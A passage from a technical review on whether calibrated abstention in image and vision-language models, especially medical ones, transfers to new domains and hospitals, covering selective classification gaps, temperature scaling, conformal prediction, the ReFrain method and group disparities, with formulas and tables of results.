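If this is right, abstention should transfer well to new subjects but badly to new reasons for abstaining. The evidence fits, although it comes from different models and measures. TIDE kept blank and swapped images as its invalid inputs and lost almost nothing on domains left out of training. Rep2Act's AUROC fell close to chance on benchmarks that made questions unanswerable in other ways. So the premise gives little reason to expect failure when developers can reproduce the invalid inputs a model will receive.

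Wider training can also help with problems that developers did not anticipate. Fisch and colleagues kept a prediction model fixed and trained a separate selector to accept only cases where the model's confidence was reliable. If $f(X)$ is the stated probability of an outcome $Y$ and $g(X)=1$ means that the selector accepts the case, the aim is

$$P\bigl(Y=1\mid f(X)=\alpha,\;g(X)=1\bigr)=\alpha$$

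for every stated probability $\alpha$ among the accepted cases. Among accepted patients with a stated cancer risk of 70%, for example, 70% should develop cancer. The selector learned from many altered copies of the training data, each with a different simulated disturbance.

The researchers then tested it on simulated and natural disturbances that were not in training. Across coverage levels, calibration error was 18% to 25% lower than with standard ways of choosing cases, such as accepting the most confident predictions. Training on some disturbances therefore helped with others, but Fisch and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed, because it depends on how well the simulated disturbances represent the real ones.

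### Cues that belong to the training data

A confidence signal may work on one dataset because it relies on a pattern that happens to accompany errors there. For example, a probe could learn that blurred photographs from a certain camera tend to produce wrong answers, or that questions about tables with empty cells are unanswerable. In other datasets, the pattern may be missing or may not indicate errors.

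*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) offers some evidence that fine visual detail can be such a cue. Its premise is that distribution shifts mainly alter high-frequency patterns, such as texture and noise. The method filters out some of this detail during training, then removes the part of a training update that would worsen calibration on familiar images.

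The method reduced calibration error by 40% on Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting cancer in which the test slides come from a hospital absent from training. It did so without using any images from that hospital. This suggests that fine detail had contributed to the unreliable confidence, although the method's other step may account for some of the improvement.

Misleading cues can damage accuracy just as easily. A classifier that relies on the colour of a hospital's stain may misdiagnose as well as misjudge its chance of error. Such cues would make calibrated abstention transfer less readily than accuracy only if the confidence signal depended on them more than the answers do. That is likely when a developer trains a small probe on a few thousand marked answers from one source, while the underlying model learned from far more data. It is less likely when confidence comes directly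 from the probabilities the model uses to choose its answers.

### The gap from perfect ranking

To separate a loss of accuracy from a loss of ranking, it helps to compare a system with the best it could do at its own accuracy. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) call the difference the selective classification gap. Let $a$ be the accuracy when the system answers everything, and $\mathrm{acc}_c$ its accuracy on the answers it keeps at coverage $c$. The gap is

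$$\Delta(c)=\min\left(1,\frac{a}{c}\right)-\mathrm{acc}_c$$

With perfect ranking, a system that is 70% accurate makes no errors until its coverage exceeds 70%. In the opening table of ten answers, the order with one error at the top has four right answers among the first five, so its accuracy at 50% coverage is 80%, 20 points below perfect ranking. At 80% coverage the gap is zero, because both orders include all seven right answers and one error.

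Rabanser and Papernot bound the measured gap by the sum of five terms:

$$\widehat\Delta(c)\le\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

- Bayes noise, $\varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}$, is uncertainty that remains however well a model reads the input. If a blurred shadow is equally likely to be a tumour or a harmless scar, the best possible reader will still be wrong half the time.
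- Approximation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$, covers cases that the best possible reader would get right but this model gets wrong, for example because it is too small to learn the pattern.
- Ranking error, $\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}$, is the accuracy lost by keeping the wrong answers. If the best half of the answers would be right 95% of the time and the half that the system keeps is right 85% of the time, the ranking error is 10 points.
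- Statistical error, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$, comes from testing on a limited sample. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many cases.
- The remaining term, $\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$, covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

The sum of the terms is only an upper limit on the actual gap. The terms also overlap, because a larger model may both answer better and rank its answers better, and shift can increase the ranking error as well as having its own term. The decomposition is more useful for listing possible causes than for measuring exactly how much each one contributes.

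### Why temperature scaling leaves the gap open

Temperature scaling leaves the gap almost unchanged because it rarely alters the order of the confidence scores. Let $m_j$ be the amount by which the chosen answer's raw score exceeds that of rival $j$. At temperature $T$, the confidence is

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j e^{-m_j/T}}$$

When there are only two possible answers, an answer with a larger margin over its rival has higher confidence at every temperature. With three or more, changing the temperature can change which of two answers has higher confidence. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, one answer leads both of its rivals by 1 point, and another leads its rivals by 0.1 and 3 points. At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 57.6% and 51.2%. At 3, they are 41.1% and 42.8%, so the second answer ranks higher.

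The researchers argue that such swaps are rare because two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since a pair can stay reversed at every temperature beyond the crossing. Their measurements are more convincing. The table comes from Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), which includes the same experiments. The table gives the average gap over all coverage levels, in percentage points, for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories.

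| Source of confidence | ECE, small network | Average gap, small network | ECE, WideResNet-50 | Average gap, WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | 14.2% | 8.6 | 6.6% | 3.1 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.8% | 8.5 | 5.0% | 3.2 |
| Self-adaptive training | 11.6% | 8.1 | 4.6% | 2.8 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 1.9% | 6.5 | 3.0% | 2.6 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the calibration error but reduced the gap by only 0.1 points. An ensemble, which averages the probabilities of five separately trained networks, had slightly worse calibration than temperature scaling but a clearly smaller gap. Averaging can reorder the answers because the networks' predictions differ more on some images than others. An ensemble is also usually more accurate, which may explain part of its advantage. Self-adaptive training, which revises uncertain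 labels during training, helped a little.

### The gap under synthetic shifts and at another hospital

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap under three kinds of shift. In the simplest test, they trained a classifier to separate artificial points in two interlocking crescents, then slanted, rotated or moved the test points without changing their labels. In a more realistic test, they distorted small photographs in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at increasing severity. The third test used the Camelyon17 slides from another hospital.

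In all three tests, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below its upper limit, and for the photographs the gap grew as the distortion became more severe. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention no longer isolated the easy cases and that the classifiers became confidently wrong. The Camelyon17 result matters most here because it involves a real change of hospital rather than an artificial distortion.

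The wider gap is still weaker evidence of damaged ranking than it seems, because the gap also depends on accuracy. If confidence ranks answers at random, $\mathrm{acc}_c$ equals $a$ at every coverage, and the average gap is $-a\ln a$. That is about 9 points for a model with 90% accuracy and 25 points for one with 70%. A shift that lowers accuracy can therefore widen the gap even if the ranking is no worse. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues found that accuracy falls substantially on the new hospital's slides, which probably explains part of the wider gap.

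### Accuracy across kinds of medical image

Much, though not all, of a model's accuracy can transfer between medical tasks. In *Med-R1*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B, an open two-billion-parameter model, on one kind of medical image at a time and tested it on eight. The questions were multiple choice. For each one, the model wrote four replies, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. A reply earned reward for choosing the right option and for following the required format, but not for stating doubt.

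The table shows accuracy on three of the eight kinds of image and the average over all eight. The third column gives the average accuracy of the seven models trained on a different kind of image.

| Test images | Before training | Trained on another kind | Trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 39.3% | 75.1% | 95.9% |
| CT | 45.1% | 61.7% | 98.3% |
| Ultrasound | 30.9% | 51.2% | 99.9% |
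| Average of all eight | 38.1% | 66.1% | 96.7% |

Models trained on one kind of image outperformed the untrained model on other kinds in all 56 combinations. The paper presents an average accuracy of 69.9% as evidence of transfer to unseen kinds of image, but that average includes the kind each model was trained on. Excluding that kind, the average is 66.1%. Training raised accuracy by about 59 percentage points on the kind used in training and 28 points on the others, so just under half of the gain carried over.

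Some of that gain may come from learning the benchmark rather than medicine. In a separate test, training a model only on anatomy questions raised its accuracy at naming the type of scan from 59.9% to 98.6%. The model may already have been able to recognise many scan types and learned to answer in the required form. Accuracy, like abstention, transfers more easily when the new test resembles the old one.

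Lai and colleagues did not measure confidence or abstention, so their results can't show whether either transfers less well than accuracy. After training with the same reinforcement learning method, MedVLM-R1's confidence ranked its answers no better than chance, but that result comes from a different model and doesn't measure transfer.

### Comparing losses on different scales

Even when researchers measure both accuracy and calibration, it isn't obvious which has transferred worse. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on unfamiliar subtypes of familiar categories, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is then tested on others. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets and by 7 to 13 points on a fourth. Average confidence fell by only 2 to 16 points across the four, and calibration error rose from 2–10% to 19–28%.

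On three of the four datasets, accuracy fell by more percentage points than calibration error rose. Relative to its starting value, calibration error changed far more than accuracy did. Calibration got worse largely because accuracy fell. If accuracy had stayed the same, the slightly lower confidence would have done little harm. The experiment is good evidence that confidence falls too little when accuracy falls, but it doesn't show that calibration fails when accuracy holds.

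Confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which recalibration can't repair. As a result, far more of the classifiers' answers were wrong at the same coverage.

Coverage at a fixed risk is closer to what a user cares about, but it exaggerates the contrast with accuracy in another way, because a few confident errors can remove most of the coverage. The CARE model kept 73% of its accuracy when it moved from mathematics to other subjects, but only 37% of its coverage at 5% risk. The loss is smaller but still substantial when measured against the coverage that perfect ranking would allow at each accuracy.

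### When the claim holds

Calibrated abstention can transfer even when accuracy does not, so it does not always transfer less readily than accuracy. Suppose a model answers four-option questions about familiar photographs with 90% accuracy and states 90% confidence. On the same kind of question about an unfamiliar type of scan, it can only guess, and it states 25% confidence. Its accuracy falls to 25%, but its calibration is still perfect. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 80%, it declines every scan question.

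Calibrated abstention is most likely to transfer less readily than accuracy when a shift leaves the images readable but changes how often answers with a given confidence score are correct. A different disease rate or a different mix of easy and hard images can cause this. The gap is also likely when the required error rate is very low, because a few confident mistakes then matter more than a small change in accuracy. When a model should decline because the image lacks the necessary evidence, the greatest risk is a reason for declining that it did not encounter in training.

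The claim is weaker when developers can set a new threshold and the model's confidence still ranks its answers well, or when the new invalid inputs resemble those in training. It can also fail for an underconfident model, since a fall in accuracy may bring its accuracy closer to its confidence. On medical images, the evidence only partly supports the claim. With BICR, a threshold chosen without medical labels often missed its target error rate, but the VLMs' accuracy was also low, and using medical answers marked right or wrong made some safe thresholds possible.

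## Restoring reliable abstention in a new setting

The easiest way to restore abstention at a new hospital is to change only the confidence threshold below which the model abstains. This works if right answers on the hospital's own images still tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. If they don't, the hospital needs a different way to score confidence or a retrained model.

### A new threshold from local cases

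Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong. It picks a threshold, collects $n$ answers above it from different patients, and has a radiologist mark them. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance that all $n$ answers were right would be $0.95^n$, which first drops below 5% at 59 answers:

$$0.95^{58}\approx 0.051,\qquad 0.95^{59}\approx 0.048$$

So 59 accepted answers without an error let the hospital say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. At 40% coverage, that means labelling about 148 cases. (With the threshold already fixed, the hospital could save effort by running the model first and marking only the accepted answers.)

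A single error raises the requirement to 93 accepted answers. At a true error rate of 5%, the chance of seeing either no errors or one must now be at most 5%:

$$0.95^{n}+n\,(0.05)\,(0.95)^{n-1}\le 0.05$$

| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed | Cases needed at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 148 |
| 1 | 93 | 233 |
| 2 | 124 | 310 |

The hospital must decide in advance how many answers to check. If it stops at 59 when there are no errors but continues to 93 after one, a model with a true error rate of 5% has two chances to pass and will pass about 7.5% of the time. Many good models will also fail a test this small. A model with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of getting 59 answers right in a row, and a 44% chance of making at most one error in 93.

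These numbers don't account for searching among thresholds, which raised the minimum from 59 to 168 in Khanmohammadi and colleagues' calculation. A hospital can avoid much of this increase by choosing the threshold on one batch of cases and checking it on another.

The hospital should use its first labelled cases to check the ranking, because no choice of threshold can fix a poor one, such as MedGemma-27B's on tissue patches. If only the disease rate has changed, correcting the probabilities for the new rate may be enough.

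### Conformal prediction and the change of site

Conformal prediction also uses labelled cases to obtain a guarantee, but it produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The user chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, for example 90% of the time. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but "containment rate" is clearer because "coverage" also means the share of questions a system answers.

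With 99 labelled cases, the method computes a score for each, such as one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new case includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. For $n$ cases and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the method takes the score at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

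Like a certified threshold, this guarantee requires the labelled cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new case's score then has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 of the 100. At another hospital, the model may generally give the right answer a lower probability, which makes high scores more common and breaks the guarantee. For brain scans, *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) lists scanner strength, manufacturers' scan settings and patient demographics as causes of such differences.

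Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, showed this problem in tissue slide images. They trained tumour classifiers on images from three clinics and used 1,000 labelled patches to set the size of the answer sets. The sets contained the correct answer at the target rate on new patches from those clinics, but not on patches from two others. They also missed the target rate when the researchers kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of tumour patches.

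Recalibrating on 1,000 patches from the new clinics restored the guarantee. However, the whole collection has only 50 annotated slides, so those patches came from few patients, and the result supports the guarantee more strongly for new patches than for new patients.

The containment rate can fall far below its target in a new setting. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), the target was 90%, but models that predict kidney disease from patient records reached only 22% to 25% on patients from another database. Two of the models almost always gave a single answer, so their output looked decisive even though it was wrong for about three quarters of the patients.

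A hospital could monitor the containment rate for signs of distribution shift, but it would need labelled cases. Tests that use only unlabelled data are less informative. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applied two such tests to business records from the COVID-19 period. Both detected a shift in every task, but neither could distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it remained reliable.

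Weighted conformal prediction is designed to correct for the shift by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. If a type of scanner produced 5% of the old images and produces 20% of the new ones, each old image from it counts four times. This requires images from the new hospital, but not labels for them. It can't help with a scanner that is absent from the old data, and it assumes that the relation between an image and its right answer hasn't changed.

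Another variant, adaptive conformal inference, adjusts the sets as the right answers become known. On the business data, it restored the containment rate under severe shift, but the sets became much less informative.

Conformal prediction is also a poor rule for abstention. Some systems answer only when the set contains a single possibility, but Mehrtens and colleagues point out that this doesn't control the error rate among those answers. Suppose the sets in a yes/no task contain the right answer in 90% of cases. The system might give one right answer in 80% of cases, one wrong answer in 10%, and both possibilities in 10%, so about 89% of its single answers would be right. But it could also give both possibilities in 90% of cases and one wrong answer in the other 10%, and then all its single answers would be wrong. To control errors among accepted answers, a hospital should test those answers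 directly.

### Scores designed for shifted data

A different confidence score may rank answers better without any change to the model. Liang and colleagues use the margin between the two highest raw scores, before the model converts them to probabilities. Temperature scaling can reorder answers ranked by probability, but not answers ranked by this margin.

They tested this score on mixtures of familiar and shifted data. The next table gives the average error rate among accepted answers, first over all coverage levels and then over levels up to 10%, where only the most confident answers are accepted.

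| Test data | Probability, all levels | Margin, all levels | Probability, up to 10% | Margin, up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs (ImageNet) | 3.38% | 2.39% | 3.20% | 0.16% |
| The same, plus distorted photographs | 5.93% | 4.77% | 4.52% | 0.24% |
| The same, plus distorted photographs and new categories | 6.56% | 5.43% | 5.21% | 0.34% |
| Wildlife photographs, familiar and new locations | 10.1% | 10.0% | 1.38% | 1.84% |
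| Product reviews (text), familiar and new reviewers | 14.0% | 14.2% | 1.88% | 1.83% |

The margin already helped a great deal on ImageNet before the researchers added shifted images, so it seems to have corrected a weakness in that classifier's probabilities, not damage caused by the shift. It gave no clear benefit on wildlife photographs from new locations, which of these tests is the most similar to a change of hospital.

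Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, start from the best possible score. Let $p_c(x)$ be how common an input like $x$ is among the cases the classifier gets right, and $p_w(x)$ how common it is among those it gets wrong. The score is the likelihood ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other rule that rejects the same share of right answers lets fewer wrong ones through. But nobody knows the two distributions. One method Heng and Soh propose estimates the ratio from labelled examples, using the classifier's internal representation of each image. A new image scores highly if it is closer to examples the classifier got right than to those it got wrong.

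They tested a CLIP model on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, including sketches, distorted images and objects in unusual positions. The average error rate over all coverage levels was 8.43% with the model's probabilities, 5.67% with the margin and 5.01% with the margin combined with this distance score. The margin accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. On product reviews from new reviewers, the best combination lowered the rate only from 13.9% to 13.6%.

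The labelled examples came from ImageNet, so the method doesn't necessarily need labels from the new setting, but it does need many labelled images. On ImageNet itself, the error rate was 4.83% using the margin alone, 4.81% with about one labelled image per category, 4.58% with about ten per category, and 3.98% with all the labelled images.

Neither study tested medical images or models that write free text. Even if one of these scores works on scans, a hospital must still set and check a threshold for it.

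### A veto with a limit on lost answers

Fine-tuning a VLM for a hospital's own questions can improve its answers, but adding abstention afterwards may discard some of them. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, proposes a method called ReFrain that limits this loss and leaves the model's weights unchanged:

- A linear probe reads the scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, and estimates whether the question is answerable.
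- A set of labelled answerable questions determines the threshold. ReFrain takes the highest one that keeps the loss of correct answers within a chosen budget.
- If the probe's score is below the threshold, ReFrain replaces the answer with the "none of the above" option shown in the question. Otherwise it leaves the answer alone.

The budget limits false abstention but doesn't limit the error rate among accepted answers. ReFrain can reject a right answer, but it can't replace that answer with another substantive option or correct a wrong answer to an answerable question.

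Zhang tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-3B after fine-tuning the model on 677 answerable multiple-choice questions from MM-UPD. He trained the probe on those questions and 677 unanswerable ones. The test had 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable questions, including versions that differed only in the order of the options. The last column of the table comes from a second test with the models and thresholds frozen.

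| Method | Correct abstention | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Correct abstention, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 54.63% | – | – | 21.69% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in calibration | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 41.79% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | 66.05% |
| Same probe, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 | – |
| Retraining on unanswerable examples | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | 70.96% |

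With its default threshold, the same probe caught more unanswerable questions but lost 298 correct answers instead of 8. Setting a budget doesn't guarantee that losses will stay within it, and when Zhang allowed a 1% loss in calibration, ReFrain lost 1.24% in the test. Only the zero-loss setting has a useful bound. If a new group of questions about one image is exchangeable with the 183 groups used for calibration, the chance of losing any correct answer in that group is at most 1 in 184.

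The second test used 228 new question clusters based on science diagrams. At the 0.5% budget, ReFrain abstained correctly on 66.05% of the unanswerable questions and lost none of the 836 correct answers. The diagrams came from a different collection, but the questions had the same multiple-choice format and were unanswerable for the same three reasons. The test therefore covers new clusters, not a new domain such as medical images.

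Results also depended on the reason for abstaining. Correct abstention stayed at about 60% when the right option was missing and at 85% to 87% when the options didn't fit the question, but fell from 68% to 34% when the image didn't fit the question. He and Chen found that nearly all the MM-UPD cases with missing or unsuitable options can be identified from the text alone, so the probe may rely partly on wording in those cases. Difficulty could also explain the drop for mismatched images, because the retrained model's score also fell on them, from 83% to 49%.

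A hospital could reset ReFrain's threshold using only answerable questions, which are easier to collect than unanswerable ones. But if the probe can't tell the two apart on scans, a strict limit on wrongly declining answerable questions will leave the model still answering most unanswerable ones. ReFrain also needs a "none of the above" option, so free-text use would require a different way to decline.

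### Patients hidden by the average

A threshold can meet its target for patients overall and still miss it for a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied classifiers on five datasets, including one of chest X-rays. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy on all five, but on photographs of faces it lowered accuracy for the group on which the classifier was already least accurate.

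The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, some of whom may still be undiagnosed. For patients with fluid but no tube, accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell as the classifier abstained more.

Suppose a model is right about 810 of 900 patients in the majority group and 40 of 100 in a smaller group, for an overall accuracy of 85%. An abstention threshold then leaves 500 answers for the majority group, 490 of them right, and 30 for the smaller group, 10 of them right. Overall accuracy rises to 94%, but accuracy in the smaller group falls from 40% to 33%.

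Jones and colleagues also trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention. With those models, raising the abstention rate improved accuracy for every group. This training requires knowing each training example's group.

Checking each group separately takes many more cases. If a group makes up 5% of the accepted answers, the hospital needs about 1,180 accepted answers to obtain 59 from that group, which takes about 2,950 cases at 40% coverage. It could reduce this number by seeking out patients from the group.

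Separate thresholds for each group can help, but they don't remove the effect of a new site. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested them on predictions of death in intensive care, with patients grouped by whether their records contained a chosen measurement. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the containment rate in the worst group moved a median of 1.9 percentage points closer to its target. When the researchers evaluated hospitals separately in one dataset, the gain shrank for all three models and became a loss for one.

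Part of the reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the containment rate is 95% at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the average is 90%. Good results pooled over many hospitals therefore don't show that a threshold works at any one of them.

### The work that abstention creates

Every question the model declines goes back to a clinician. At 40% coverage, a department with 200 scans a day must still read 120 of them. The best certified coverage that Khanmohammadi and colleagues obtained on SLAKE with a shared threshold was 11.5%, which would leave the department 177 scans to read. The share of reading time saved is probably smaller than the coverage, because the declined scans are likely to be harder than average and someone must keep checking a sample of the accepted ones.

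A hospital can weigh this work against the harm from errors. In a classical rule that Liang and colleagues describe, each error carries a penalty of 1 and each abstention a penalty of $\varepsilon$, so the best policy is to abstain whenever the chance of error exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the penalty for reviewing a scan is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the model should abstain when its chance of error is above 5%. If a backlog doubles the review penalty, the cutoff rises to 10%. The rule depends on accurate probabilities, and a missed cancer needs a different penalty from a harmless mistake.

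### Retraining on local unanswerable examples

Retraining can teach a model to recognise missing evidence that its current scores don't reflect, but it also changes the answers to questions the model could already handle. In Zhang's first test, a model retrained on the same 1,354 examples used for the probe correctly abstained much more often than ReFrain at the 0.5% budget, but it lost 140 correct answers, while ReFrain lost 8. The retrained model also kept 23 of the 57 answers that the earlier fine-tuning had corrected, while ReFrain kept 55.

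Average accuracy can hide such changes. After training with another method, CLIP-UP, the model got 62 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected 41 earlier errors. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, although results changed on 103 questions. A clinician who had learned which questions the model handled well could rely on it for some that it now gets wrong.

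Retraining did better in the second test. It abstained correctly about five percentage points more often than ReFrain, lost four correct answers and corrected five wrong ones. Zhang trained one small model once for this comparison, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

The examples a hospital needs depend on what it wants the model to catch. It can easily make blank and mismatched inputs from its own images, as Ahmed and colleagues did. Examples with a cropped lung or a question about the wrong side take more work, because a radiologist must confirm that the question can't be answered from the remaining image. The hospital also needs answerable questions about its own images to measure how often the model wrongly abstains and, with a method like TIDE, to adjust how readily it declines.

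Any threshold needs rechecking after retraining, even if the new training data contains no unanswerable questions. When Zhang fitted ReFrain to the original Qwen model with no losses allowed in calibration, it abstained correctly on 67.85% of unanswerable questions. After he fine-tuned the model on answerable questions and fitted ReFrain again, it abstained correctly on 61.94%.
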